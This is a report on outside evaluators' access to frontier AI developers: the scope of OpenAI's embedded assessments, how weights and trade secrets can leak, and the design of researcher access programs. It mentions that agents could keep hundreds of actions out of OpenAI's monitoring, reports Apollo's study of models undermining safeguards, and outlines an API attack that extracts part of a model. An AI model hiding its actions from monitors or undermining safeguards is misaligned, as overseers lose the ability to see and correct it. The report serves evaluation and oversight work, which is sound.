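|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Whether models try to undermine safeguards, and whether OpenAI could detect it | Unwanted behavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Models' internal workings during training runs |
| Duration | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks | Unclear |
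| Staff approval by OpenAI | Unclear | Unclear | Yes | Unclear |
| Interviews | Employees OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | None listed | Researchers OpenAI has approved | Unclear |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence | Confidential information | Non-public information; no results on internal-only models | Confidential information |
| Payment | Unclear | None, under METR's general policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
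| Right to disclose refusals | Yes, if OpenAI declines to confirm what employees said | Unclear | Yes, for requests for more access | Unclear |

OpenAI lets METR sample a model at several points during a reinforcement learning run. A run is one continuous period of training in which the model receives rewards for successful behavior.

Apollo's team of six is investigating four claims: that training did not encourage models to undermine safeguards, that demanding tests do not provoke such behavior, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind an attempt. Apollo can examine relevant code, data and training results, and can query versions of a model saved during training. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that OpenAI may withhold information for technical, security or intellectual property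 reasons, but agreed not to do so merely because the information is unfavorable.

Apollo's interviews come with more conditions. If an employee who isn't on OpenAI's approved list contacts Apollo, the team has to involve OpenAI before a substantive conversation. Apollo also can't publish what it learned from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. For example, if an engineer mentioned that a monitoring system was switched off for a weekend, Apollo would need OpenAI's confirmation or its own evidence, such as a gap in the logs, before publishing that. If OpenAI declined to confirm the statement, Apollo could report the refusal and explain how it limited its conclusions.

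Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain such limits "meta-transparency" and describes it as an essential part of the agreement. This right partly addresses the problem in Dye's model. Readers still can't see the missing evidence, but they can distinguish a question Apollo never asked from one OpenAI declined to answer, so they know which gaps to be suspicious of.

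Similarly, Transluce can ask for more access during the pilot, and it will report what it requested, whether OpenAI approved, and how the decision affected its conclusions. Transluce has editorial control over its report, but OpenAI can ask it to remove non-public information. If they disagree, Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board.

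The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is more damaging. According to Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the team will have access to at least one such model but may publish only about released ones. Readers can't treat Transluce's silence about the internal model as bad news, because Transluce would have to stay silent whatever it found. The board committee will receive the full report, so someone outside OpenAI's management can act on it, but the public would have to trust the committee to do so.

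METR's agreement with OpenAI is narrower than the one METR wanted. In October, METR proposed a broad survey of unwanted behavior, including an analysis of internal incidents. Mother Jones reported that METR thought evaluators should ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. OpenAI instead limited the first assessment to one training run, although METR can set its own priorities within the agreed access. OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that this was "less expansive" than METR's proposal. A second assessment, of OpenAI's monitoring, depends on the two sides agreeing on its scope.

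A developer can protect itself more effectively by choosing what researchers examine than by redacting their report. If METR examines one training run and finds nothing wrong, OpenAI has no unfavorable finding to remove, even if another run has a problem. OpenAI chose its largest run, which is probably a better place to look than one picked at random, but a good result there would be little evidence about the internal incidents METR had wanted to study.

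Goodfire will publish some of what it learns from its work for OpenAI's researchers. thezvi cited a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire had turned it down. The refusal may be reassuring about Goodfire's independence, but it is unusual for a company to assess a developer that might still want to buy it.

### OpenAI's defense and its critics

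OpenAI defended the agreements as a serious start. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work with outside assessors, said that OpenAI was giving them deep access to some of the most sensitive tools and models its researchers use, and that it had chosen the ones that matter most for assessing important safety claims. A spokesperson told NPR that no standards exist for embedded evaluations and that OpenAI expected to deepen these relationships over time. Assessors could ask to speak to employees who weren't on the approved list and could get official statements about things they had learned informally. OpenAI also said that it had developed its procedures with the assessors' input and that their access could help "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", as quoted by ITPro.

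A narrow scope has some advantages. Apollo has four months to examine four defined claims, and it may reach firmer conclusions about them than six people could reach about the whole company. An evaluator that can investigate anything also has to learn how an unfamiliar organization works, and the Hugging Face inquiry showed how quickly the available records can overwhelm a small team.

Critics mainly object that the arrangement differs from what OpenAI promised. Korbak called Altman's September pledge "an awkward overpromise" that the company now wanted to abandon quietly. He argued that embedded auditing would achieve its aims only if auditors had employee-level access and were not simply hired for a specific job. Transluce said its own access was not comparable to an employee's.

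Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, objected that only two of the four organizations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's Slack, the messaging system where staff discuss their work. She said employees help outside researchers find their blind spots. This is a strong point, because researchers can request a document only if they know or suspect it exists. They can learn which documents to request from an employee or an old Slack conversation.

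Mother Jones, whose parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright, argued that a truly independent investigation would not let OpenAI have the final say on much of what evaluators examine or set different terms for each evaluator. Different terms make sense when evaluators do different jobs, but they make the reports harder to compare and let a developer grant generous publication rights on one subject while keeping tighter control over another.

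Some critics still thought the agreements were worth having. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, called METR's scope extremely narrow but considered the collaborations a reasonable first step. Transluce and OpenAI plan a follow-up of about eight weeks in early 2027. Transluce would get access to more models and to information about how test results influence decisions to release them, but they have not finalized the details.

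## Exposure of trade secrets and model weights

Two people familiar with the October talks told Reuters that Anthropic and OpenAI worried evaluators' findings could reveal trade secrets. A rival that learns how a developer trained its model can use the same method for its own next model. A frontier model can cost well over $100 million to train, but anyone who copies its weights can run it for the price of the computing power.

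Model weights and training methods leak in different ways. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up a terabyte, so stealing it requires a drive or a fast connection, while a training method may fit in a sentence that a researcher can remember.

### What can leak at each depth

With black-box access (AL1), the main danger is distillation, in which someone asks a model a huge number of questions and trains a copy on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that the Chinese company DeepSeek may have done this through its API. An evaluator who tests a model before release also learns that it exists and roughly how good it is. The evaluator may also see the model's full reasoning text, which companies often only summarize for customers and which a rival could train on.

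Grey-box access (AL2) exposes some of the model's architecture and much of its safeguard design. An evaluator who can fine-tune the model and see how its safety filters respond may learn how to bypass them. Charnock and colleagues warn that this information could help attackers if it leaked. White-box access (AL3) also exposes details of the training data, and puts the weights at risk if the evaluator can read them directly.

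Embedded assessors can learn things that have little to do with the model they are testing, such as plans for a future product. OpenAI says its assessors get some of the same resources as its researchers, including source code, training data and monitoring systems (quoted by thezvi). Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that METR wanted ideal access to include training code. That code would help METR work out why a model misbehaves, but it would also be one of the most useful things a competitor could obtain.

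The best-known leak from a research program involved Meta's LLaMA model. In February 2023 Meta sent the model's weights to approved researchers, and about a week later somebody posted them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. More careful vetting might have helped, but Meta gave up its main protection when it let the weights leave its servers.

### What ordinary API outputs revealed

Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024) that an API can leak part of a model even when the weights stay put. Before a language model picks the next token, it represents the text so far as a list of numbers. The length of that list is called the hidden dimension, and it is a basic measure of the model's size. The final layer then turns the list into a score for every token in the vocabulary:

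z = W × h

Here h is the list, W is the final layer's weights and z is the set of scores. If h has 2,048 numbers and the vocabulary has 50,000 tokens, the 50,000 scores can vary in only 2,048 independent ways. Someone who collects the scores for 3,000 prompts will find that only 2,048 of the sets are independent and that the rest are combinations of them. They can then infer that the hidden dimension is 2,048, and can use the same data to recover W, up to a change of coordinates.

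The APIs returned probabilities for only a few of the most likely tokens, but OpenAI's also let customers make chosen tokens more likely. Carlini and colleagues pushed different tokens to the top in turn and used the results to reconstruct the scores for all tokens. They extracted the final layer of two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for less than $20. They also found the hidden dimension of GPT-3.5 Turbo, a much more widely used model, and estimated that extracting its final layer would cost less than $2,000. OpenAI confirmed the hidden dimension and asked them not to publish it.

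The attack recovered only a small part of a model. In GPT-3, whose dimensions OpenAI has published, the final layer would hold about 0.35 percent of the 175 billion parameters. Still, Carlini and colleagues told the affected companies before publishing, and OpenAI and Google changed their APIs to make the attack harder. One defense the researchers discussed was to stop customers from combining token probabilities with the feature that makes chosen tokens more likely.

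Defenses like this also affect honest researchers, who use token probabilities to measure rare behavior. A developer could keep the old features for vetted researchers and remove them for everyone else. Removing them for everyone would avoid the vetting but also prevent the research that depends on them.

### One intermediary for several rivals

Sharing an intermediary can reduce the number of organizations that hold a developer's secrets. Suppose a developer works with five small evaluators, each with a 2 percent chance of a security breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, the developer has a 9.6 percent chance of being exposed to at least one. A single intermediary with professional security staff might have a 1 percent chance of a breach in a year.

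But a breach at the single intermediary would expose all four developers at once. The intermediary would also be a more tempting target, since a state hacking group that ignores a small nonprofit might spend months attacking an organization with material from four frontier developers. In the example, each developer is safer with the shared intermediary unless the intermediary's chance of a breach exceeds 9.6 percent.

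In 2025, thieves stole login tokens for Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their customer records in Salesforce's business software. The tokens let them copy large volumes of data from those companies without breaking into each one separately. An AI intermediary could limit the damage from a similar breach by keeping each developer's material on that developer's own systems rather than in a central store.

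It can't do the same with what its staff remember. An evaluator who has seen how one company trains its models may suggest a similar idea at another without realizing where it came from. Reuters reported that one measure under discussion would stop evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. METR has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, so any such rule would presumably apply to individuals rather than whole organizations.

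Separate teams make evaluations more expensive. Covering four developers at once with teams of six takes 24 people, and few people have the right skills. They also lose some of the benefit of a shared evaluator, because someone who has studied one company's monitoring system is more likely to notice what is missing from another's.

### The taskforce's access and risk matrix

*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to map these risks. It comes from a taskforce at the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense and security think tank, and draws on three online workshops and individual consultations with 39 experts in total, including evaluators, cybersecurity specialists and people from frontier developers. Google supported the project and, as a developer, has an interest in its findings,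 though the paper includes a disclaimer that its views are not necessarily Google's.

The resulting matrix rates how much each kind of access contributes to each security risk. The table gives the ratings for the four risks most directly related to secrets. "Capability reconstruction" means learning enough about a developer's methods to build a similar model, and "lingering access" means access that continues after the work ends. A dash means the taskforce gave no rating.

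| Kind of access | Model theft | Capability reconstruction | Accidental exposure | Lingering access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompts and outputs | Medium | Low | Low | Medium |
| Reading model internals | High | Medium | High | – |
| Changing model internals | Medium | – | Medium | High |
| System prompts and settings | – | – | Medium | Medium |
| Training data | – | High | High | – |
| Test data and results | – | Medium | High | – |
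| Tools and connected systems | – | – | – | High |
| Computing infrastructure | Medium | Low | Medium | High |

A "high" rating means that an attack would be significantly harder without this kind of access, not that the attack is likely. Hurel and colleagues call the ratings indicative and some of the threats hypothetical. Few companies have published incidents that could be used to check the ratings.

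The taskforce considered changing a model's internals the most dangerous kind of access overall, mainly because someone could tamper with the model or remove its safeguards. Reading the internals and seeing the training data pose a greater risk to secrecy. The category of changing internals also includes fine-tuning, which a developer can offer through an API without revealing the weights, so its single rating covers arrangements with very different chances of a leak.

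Test results can reveal weaknesses and show where development is heading, and the taskforce rated the risk of accidental exposure as high. But an outside evaluator needs them to judge whether the company's own tests were any good, so refusing to share them would shield the company from scrutiny as well as from leaks.

### What the protective measures cost researchers

Company-owned devices protect code and documents most directly. METR and Redwood Research used OpenAI's devices in their pilot review, and Transluce will do the same. An evaluator using one can't easily copy files to a colleague or bring in a full set of tools, although Transluce has permission to use some of its own. The company can also log everything the researcher does. If it sees the test questions, it could later train a model to do well on them.

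On-site work keeps material inside the building but limits who can take part. An academic with teaching duties in another country can't easily spend six weeks at OpenAI's offices. Researchers can also easily lose some of that time, as Transluce's six weeks start in early December and include the year-end holidays.

Escorts can stop visitors from photographing a screen or entering a meeting they shouldn't attend. OpenAI used them in METR and Redwood's review. If six assessors worked 40 hours a week for 16 weeks, escorting each of them would take 3,840 hours, or about two years of one employee's time. Charnock and colleagues point out that companies may lack staff with the time and experience to run such safeguards. An escort also learns what the researchers are looking for, and employees may be less candid when an escort is present.

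A cooling-off period makes someone wait before moving to a competitor or taking on work that could create a conflict. The protocols for OpenAI's embedded assessments include such periods. They address a risk that devices and escorts can't, which is that assessors remember what they saw. If assessors had to wait six months between four-month assignments at rival developers, they could do embedded work for only four months in every ten. Returning to the same developer would be easier, which would make them more dependent on its goodwill.

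Confidentiality agreements are easy to sign and cover what people remember as well as what they copy. They work best when a leak can be traced, but a developer may never find out that a former evaluator gave a rival a useful hint about training. They also limit research, because evaluators can't ask outside experts about a puzzling result. Hurel and colleagues also recommend requiring that data be destroyed after the work. That protects the developer, but if the requirement covers transcripts, nobody else can check the evaluator's analysis later.

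An interface can let researchers run programs on the developer's computers and get back results without seeing the weights. A malicious program could still send out the weights a little at a time, so the developer has to limit how much data leaves. At 10 megabytes a day, copying a one-terabyte model would take about 274 years.

The same limit would make interpretability research harder. In a model with 100 layers and a hidden dimension of 10,000, saving one activation vector per layer for each token of a 1,000-token prompt produces a billion numbers, or about 2 gigabytes. The researcher would have to analyze the data inside the interface and export only a summary. This is workable if the interface supports the necessary tools, but it is slow when the researcher doesn't yet know what to look for. More advanced methods, such as secure enclaves (protected areas of a computer whose contents even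 its operator can't read), could allow deeper access. Charnock and colleagues think these methods must become more efficient before companies can rely on them at scale.

Some of these measures also favor established intermediaries. The taskforce suggests that developers assess evaluators' security before granting access. A professor with two students probably can't pass that assessment, but an organization with security staff can, and it can use the result with several developers.

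### Trade-secret protection

US law protects a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable measures to keep it secret and it has economic value because others don't know it. The EU has a similar rule. A secret normally stays protected when its owner shares it with an evaluator who has agreed to keep it confidential. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the US Supreme Court explained that a company loses its property right in a secret if it discloses the secret to people who have no duty to protect it.

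Some US courts have held that a trade secret lost its protection after a time-limited confidentiality agreement expired. A developer therefore has good reason to ask that an evaluator's duty of confidentiality last as long as the information remains secret, even if the evaluator's project lasts six weeks. The developer should also record what it shared, because it may later have to prove which information was secret.

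Trade-secret law requires only reasonable measures to protect secrecy. A developer that uses a confidentiality agreement, restricted accounts and clearly marked documents would have a good argument that it had met this requirement, so it can't claim that the law forces it to keep evaluators out.

Trade-secret law is less useful against someone who works out a secret from a public product. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act does not treat reverse engineering as improper by itself, so a rival that deduced a model's hidden dimension from API outputs might not have broken that law, though it could still have broken the API's terms of service. If an evaluator publishes a secret in breach of contract, the developer can sue, but competitors will still know the secret even if the developer wins.

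The Act also protects people who disclose a secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. An evaluator who thinks a developer is breaking a safety law can use this route whatever the contract says. The protection does not cover publishing the information or reporting a danger that breaks no law.

### Is secrecy a pretext?

According to thezvi, the three safety researchers OpenAI dismissed argue that its terms for embedded assessors make it easy for the company to hide things. Companies have misused secrecy before. Theranos, a blood-testing startup, cited trade secrets when outsiders asked how its devices worked. The devices didn't work as claimed, and in 2022 a jury convicted its founder of defrauding investors.

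A restriction can fairly be judged by how information would leak without it. Keeping the weights on the developer's servers is easy to justify, because LLaMA leaked after Meta sent its weights to researchers. Limits on token probabilities are also justified, because Carlini and colleagues used these probabilities to extract part of a production model.

Companies also have good reason to keep a security flaw confidential until they have fixed it. METR and Redwood found a way for OpenAI's agents to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored, according to Channel NewsAsia's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* (2026). Publishing the details early could have helped an attacker, or a model that read them. OpenAI says it has since patched the flaws affecting its production safeguards, which weakens the case for keeping the details secret, but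 METR and Redwood had not verified the fixes.

Cooling-off periods for assessors address a real risk, but developers already face a larger one from their own employees. California law voids most agreements that stop employees from joining a competitor, so an engineer can leave OpenAI for Anthropic knowing far more than any assessor does. Courts are more tolerant of contracts between businesses that restrict which projects their staff take on. A short wait for assessors seems reasonable, but a long one would be hard to justify on security grounds when the developer's own staff face no wait.

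The limits on conversations are the hardest to explain as protection against theft. OpenAI lets assessors see some source code and training data, yet Apollo must involve the company before having a substantive conversation with an employee who isn't on the approved list. The agreement the assessor signed applies whichever employee is speaking. OpenAI could answer that it can log access to files but not informal conversations, and that an employee may mention secrets unrelated to the assessment. Those concerns would justify briefing employees on what not to discuss, but they are a weaker reason for the company to know in advance who is talking to the assessors.

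The risk of leaks only partly explains the assessors' lack of access to internal Slack messages. The messages may contain product plans, legal advice and personal matters, so a developer has good reason not to share all of them, but that doesn't rule out a search of the channels where staff discuss the model under review. It is also hard to explain by leaks alone why OpenAI limited METR to one training run, because a second run would expose more material but to the same people under the same controls. OpenAI might have had other reasons, such as the staff time needed to support the work.

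Known leaks give developers some reason for caution but little reason to single out evaluators. Hurel and colleagues illustrate the risks with a Google employee accused of stealing trade secrets, DeepSeek's alleged distillation, a contractor that left instructions for training Anthropic's models in an open folder, and several other cases. Of all these cases, only the LLaMA leak came through a program for outside researchers. Embedded assessments have led to no known incident, though they are too new for that to prove much. The taskforce's *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* recommends that security concerns not impede safety-critical evaluation.

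A developer accused of using the risk of leaks as a pretext for refusing access could explain which leak each refusal is meant to prevent. It may not be able to do this in public, since describing a weakness can expose it, but it could tell someone who doesn't report to its managers. At OpenAI, the board committee that hears Transluce's appeals could ask for that explanation.

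## Why developers run their own access programs

A developer that isn't worried about leaks may still want to choose its own researchers. It can steer them toward questions it cares about, learn from their work, hire the best of them and remove anyone it stops trusting. It would lose some of these advantages by letting an intermediary choose. But it would lose less than it might expect if it still hosted the model and could revoke researchers' access.

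### What the developer gains

The most obvious benefit to developers is control over which topics researchers study. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* (2026) describes a program that gives free API credits only for work on AI safety and alignment topics the company considers high priority. A university committee with the same funding might instead support research into whether the model copies novelists' work.

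Choosing which researchers to support helps a developer recruit. The developer can see how they work before offering them a job, and probably learns more this way than from an interview. Some members of the Anthropic Fellows Program, which funds and mentors outside researchers for several months, have gone on to work at Anthropic. If an intermediary ran the program, it would get to know these researchers first.

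A developer in regular contact with researchers may also hear about a flaw before the public does, and have time to fix it. Early notice depends largely on researchers' goodwill, since neither OpenAI nor Anthropic asks recipients of credits, on its program page, to submit drafts. But researchers who want a second grant from OpenAI have to apply again, and the company tells them in its *Researcher Access Program FAQ* to include details of their progress.

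Researchers' prompts are also useful to developers because they show how skilled people try to break a model. If a university shared one key, the developer might not know which prompts came from an expert. Anthropic has required security professionals in its cyber program to let it retain their data.

A developer uses some of what it learns in its products. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) says the company expects to change both its safeguards and the program as it learns from early participants. When a professional complains that the model refused a harmless request, OpenAI finds out that its filter is too strict.

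In-house programs are also good publicity. Anthropic's *AI for Science expands to foundations and research institutions* (2026) highlights 20 partners in a program that gives scientists free credits. In 2024, Google offered academics who joined one of its cloud programs letters of support for funding applications, influence over new products, and a chance to be featured in videos and blog posts. If a foundation gave out the same credits under its own name, some of the gratitude would go to the foundation.

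A developer that reviews applications itself can decide quickly if it chooses to. Anthropic has aimed to answer cyber applicants within two business days, whereas Meta's outside reviewer typically takes weeks. But OpenAI reviews applications for research credits only four times a year and issues them four to six weeks after each review. A researcher who just misses the March review could wait until August for credits.

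Finally, a developer that runs its own program can cut off access immediately. An intermediary might insist on notice or a hearing, which could take too long if someone is using the model to write malware. This power can also hurt honest users. OpenAI removed some security professionals' access after it corrected a fault in its verification process. It apologized and asked them to reapply, but did not promise to restore their access.

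### Credits for academics and safety researchers

OpenAI's Researcher Access Program offers up to $1,000 in API credits, which expire after a year. Applicants must currently be affiliated with a university, another research organization, or a nonprofit that conducts research. OpenAI is especially interested in applicants with little funding. Its suggested topics include alignment, fairness, interpretability, misuse and effects on society, but it welcomes other ideas. Staff check that the applicant is genuine and that the project fits the company's priorities.

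Anthropic usually gives $1,000 as well. It reviews applications on the first Monday of each month and sometimes receives thousands in a week. It doesn't reply to unsuccessful applicants, and it reserves the right to reject anyone for any reason. Explaining 3,000 refusals a month at five minutes each would take 250 hours, although staff could choose from a short list of standard reasons much faster.

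Both programs cover only models that any customer can use, under the ordinary usage policy. They are closer to a discount than to special access, since a researcher with $1,000 could buy the same access. Anthropic also lets the head of a research program hold one account, share the credits among its members, and add or remove people as needed, which is a small version of the researcher API proposal.

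Google's Gemini Academic Program accepts faculty, staff and PhD students in supported countries. According to Google's *Accelerate discovery with Gemini for Research*, successful applicants receive credits and higher rate limits, which help with studies that need a large sample. Google reviews applications monthly and can withdraw the credits at its discretion. It still offered the program in June 2026, according to a copy of Google's page on Tech Dev Notes (2026). A separate Google program offers research credits for its cloud computing services, and Google generally decides on those applications in six to eight weeks, according to its *Application guidelines*.

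The companies have made much larger offers to scientists who use AI in their own fields. In July 2026, OpenAI announced free access for 100,000 academics through 2027, according to Axios' *OpenAI offers 100,000 academics free ChatGPT access* (2026). A month later, Anthropic's *Expanding our support for scientists* (2026) announced 10,000 free or discounted subscriptions. Most of this research will be about subjects such as proteins or mathematics, so it is much less likely to embarrass the developer than a study of the model itself.

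### Restricted programs for cybersecurity and biology

Programs for security and biology professionals offer models that refuse fewer requests, which users can't get by paying alone. OpenAI launched its cyber program in February 2026 and committed $10 million in credits to cyber defense, enough for 10,000 of its $1,000 research grants. The program now has two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red. Only Red reduces refusals on Astra, one of OpenAI's most capable models. Individuals need a paid plan, an identity check and a physical security key, while organizations apply separately.

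OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* says the company considers an applicant's identity, the risks, the intended use, and whether the applicant could strengthen cybersecurity more broadly. Under the June 2026 version of the terms, approved organizations could not pass their access on to outsiders. A university could therefore use its access for its own security work but not act as an intermediary for researchers elsewhere.

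OpenAI's approach to refusals has softened slightly. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's community forum, a user quoted a support reply that ruled out retries and appeals. By November 2026, OpenAI sometimes allowed another attempt, but its support staff still could not overturn or explain a refusal.

Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program has had three access tiers since October 2026 and requires a paid plan or a business account with billing set up. Anthropic says customers outside the program can look for vulnerabilities in their own code, but its safety filters may interrupt work such as malware analysis.

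Biology programs mainly admit organizations. OpenAI released GPT-Rosalind, a model for life sciences research, to selected US companies in April 2026 and to eligible organizations worldwide in September. Organizations must do research with a clear public benefit, have controls against misuse and restrict the model to approved users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026). In a related biodefense program, OpenAI pays for access for selected developers and government partners, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is giving away its life sciences AI model*.

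Vetted organizations can also apply to use OpenAI's general models for biology. The terms in OpenAI's *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* require them to report suspected misuse within 24 hours and to indemnify OpenAI against third-party claims if someone uses their access in breach of the terms. A developer can therefore shift some of its legal risk to researchers' employers without an intermediary. OpenAI exempts government bodies that can't legally sign an indemnity, which should help some public universities.

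Anthropic has moved more slowly in biology. Its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* says that in August 2026 the Fable 5 model still passed questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design to another model, Opus 5, which made Fable 5 unsuitable for professional biology research. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* then announced an access program, developed with the US government, for Mythos 5.1's advanced biology capabilities, but did not say whether the government would help choose the scientists.

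In all the programs in the table, the developer makes the final decision.

| Program | Who can apply | What they get | Size | After a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI research credits | Researchers at universities, research organizations and nonprofits | Up to $1,000 in credits | Unclear | Email; appeals only for suspended accounts |
| Anthropic research credits | AI safety and alignment researchers | Usually $1,000 in credits | Thousands of applications a month | No reply or reasons; can reapply later |
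| Google Gemini credits | Faculty, staff and PhD students | Credits and higher rate limits | Unclear | No appeal listed |
| OpenAI Daybreak | Security professionals and organizations | Fewer refusals on security work | Thousands of people and hundreds of teams planned in April 2026 | No explanation; sometimes another attempt |
| Anthropic cyber program | Security professionals on paid plans | Fewer interruptions, in three tiers | Unclear | Email; appeals unclear |
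| OpenAI biology access | Vetted organizations | General models for approved biology work | Unclear | No appeal listed |

The April figures for Daybreak come from Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers*.

### The 2024 survey of seven companies

Researchers had serious complaints about the earlier programs. For *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre and his colleagues reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere in early 2024. They found an appeals process for penalized accounts only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. They also knew that OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public interest research, and that Midjourney had suspended the most. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers.

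The complaints about favoritism came from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues. Researchers without contacts at a company might never receive an answer to an application, and there was a "strong impression" that knowing OpenAI employees helped. Longpre and his colleagues acknowledged that the sample was imperfect because it left out people whom the legal risks had deterred from doing safety research. They did not compare acceptance rates for applicants with and without contacts.

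Researcher access has improved in some ways since the survey. OpenAI now promises to email applicants after it reviews their applications. It also extended its legal protection to academic research on model safety after reading a draft of the paper. Google, which had no researcher access program at the time, now has one. Anthropic still doesn't answer unsuccessful applicants, but it tells applicants in advance that no reply means they were rejected.

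Anthropic now says openly that contacts still affect which researchers can get an exemption from its usage policy. Researchers who deliberately try to make a model misbehave can ask for one if they already work closely with an Anthropic employee, who can start the internal approval process. Anthropic refers others to its bug bounty program, which rewards people for finding ways around its safeguards. A researcher without a contact may therefore have to risk suspension to do the same experiment.

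### The case for in-house control

Anthropic has a reasonable argument for relying on its employees' contacts. An employee who has worked with a researcher for a year knows whether that researcher follows instructions, reports problems and handles dangerous material carefully. A university can confirm a researcher's degree and job, but its reviewers may never have seen the researcher test a model.

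The developer also knows the model best. Suppose a biologist asks for a version of the model without safety filters. The developer's staff may know that only one filter is blocking the work and that removing the others would make the model much more dangerous. They could switch off just that filter, while an outside committee could probably only approve or reject the request as written.

It is also fair for developers to have a say in who gets access, since they usually bear most of the loss from an accident. A developer that had to accept everyone a university approved might give all of them more limited access. Ten trusted researchers with access to a model's internals could find problems that a thousand people with ordinary accounts would miss.

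These are good reasons to give a developer a veto over dangerous access, but not to let it decide which questions are worth asking. Its staff need to understand the model to judge whether an experiment could help an attacker, but not to see that the results might embarrass the company. When the same people weigh both concerns and give no reasons, a rejected researcher can't tell which one decided the matter, and the developer can't easily show that it was fair.

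### Do researchers avoid unwelcome questions?

In-house selection can bias research in two ways. A developer may reject critical projects, and researchers who expect to reapply may avoid proposing them.

The companies favor some topics and publish them as priorities. These include subjects that could draw criticism of the companies, since OpenAI invites work on misuse and unfairness, and Google on factuality and safety. But a project on an unlisted subject, such as copyright, starts at a disadvantage.

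The evidence that researchers censor themselves is much weaker. Longpre and his colleagues reported that researchers had an incentive to study milder problems because they were unsure how companies or their peers would react. But this came from the same informal discussions, and nobody counted abandoned projects. METR and Redwood Research gave more direct evidence when they said the risk of deterring future invitations had influenced their report on the Hugging Face attack. But that was one investigation by professional evaluators, who were writing up findings rather than choosing a topic.

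Research on drugs and medical devices has better measurements of a related effect. In *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017), Andreas Lundh and colleagues found that studies sponsored by manufacturers were about a third more likely to reach favorable conclusions than other studies. But manufacturers often design the studies they sponsor, so self-censorship may explain only part of the difference. Manufacturers also usually spend far more than $1,000 on them.

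Researchers probably feel more pressure when they couldn't get the same access elsewhere. Suppose someone has an 80 percent chance of a second $1,000 grant and believes that a critical paper would lower it to 50 percent. The paper would cost them $300 on average, and few academics would drop it for that. A researcher with an exemption from the usage policy or access to an unreleased model has much more to lose, because they can't buy a replacement and losing access could end years of work.

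A developer could test for this effect by awarding some credits by lottery. If Anthropic found 400 applicants qualified and could fund only 100, it could choose the 100 at random and later compare what the funded and unfunded groups published. A smaller share of unfavorable findings among the funded researchers would suggest that the grants had influenced them. The comparison would miss questions that people dropped before they applied. But the lottery would give them less reason to drop those questions, because a critical proposal that met the basic standard would have the same chance as any other.

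## Pooled industry schemes and free riding

An in-house program mainly benefits the developer that pays for it. Companies that pay nothing can more easily free ride on a scheme that several developers fund together. For example, any company can read the published findings, and every company gains if the public comes to trust AI more.

### Why nobody joins a scheme that would benefit everyone

Suppose five developers are considering jointly funding outside research. Each contribution costs the contributor $2 million and gives each of the five developers a benefit worth $0.8 million, whether or not they contribute. If all five contribute, each receives 5 × $0.8 million = $4 million in benefits, pays $2 million and nets $2 million.

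If one developer leaves while the other four keep paying, it receives 4 × 0.8 = 3.2 and pays nothing. Each of the others could also gain by leaving, because a developer that contributes 2 gets only 0.8 back from its own contribution. If all five leave, none of them receives anything.

The scheme can change this by reserving some benefits for members. If those benefits are worth 1.5 to each member, a member gains 0.8 + 1.5 = 2.3 from contributing, which is more than the cost of 2.

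| Other developers that contribute | Net gain from staying out | Net gain from contributing | Net gain from contributing, with a members-only benefit of 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | −1.2 | 0.3 |
| 1 | 0.8 | −0.4 | 1.1 |
| 2 | 1.6 | 0.4 | 1.9 |
| 3 | 2.4 | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 3.5 |

AI developers can't easily keep the benefits of the industry's political influence or improved reputation to themselves. Jennifer Nash, who studied the environmental codes of US trade associations, pointed out that companies can benefit from an association's lobbying without joining.

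Other benefits are easier to limit to members. A shared vetting body could give its list of approved researchers only to the developers that fund it, so only they would save on vetting costs. Members could also see the full results of common tests while everyone else gets a summary, though the public would then learn less. Legal credit works well as a members-only benefit because a regulator decides who receives it. The European Commission, for example, plans lighter supervision only for companies that sign the EU Code.

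Real developers, unlike the five identical ones in the example, differ in how much they have to lose. The economist Mancur Olson argued in 1965 that one member of a small group may value a shared benefit enough to pay for it alone. A developer that gained 2.5 from its own contribution of 2 would pay it even if its four rivals paid nothing.

### The risk of opening up first

A developer may also withhold access because it doesn't want to be the only company with published flaws. If researchers examine only its models, customers may conclude that its rivals' models are safer.

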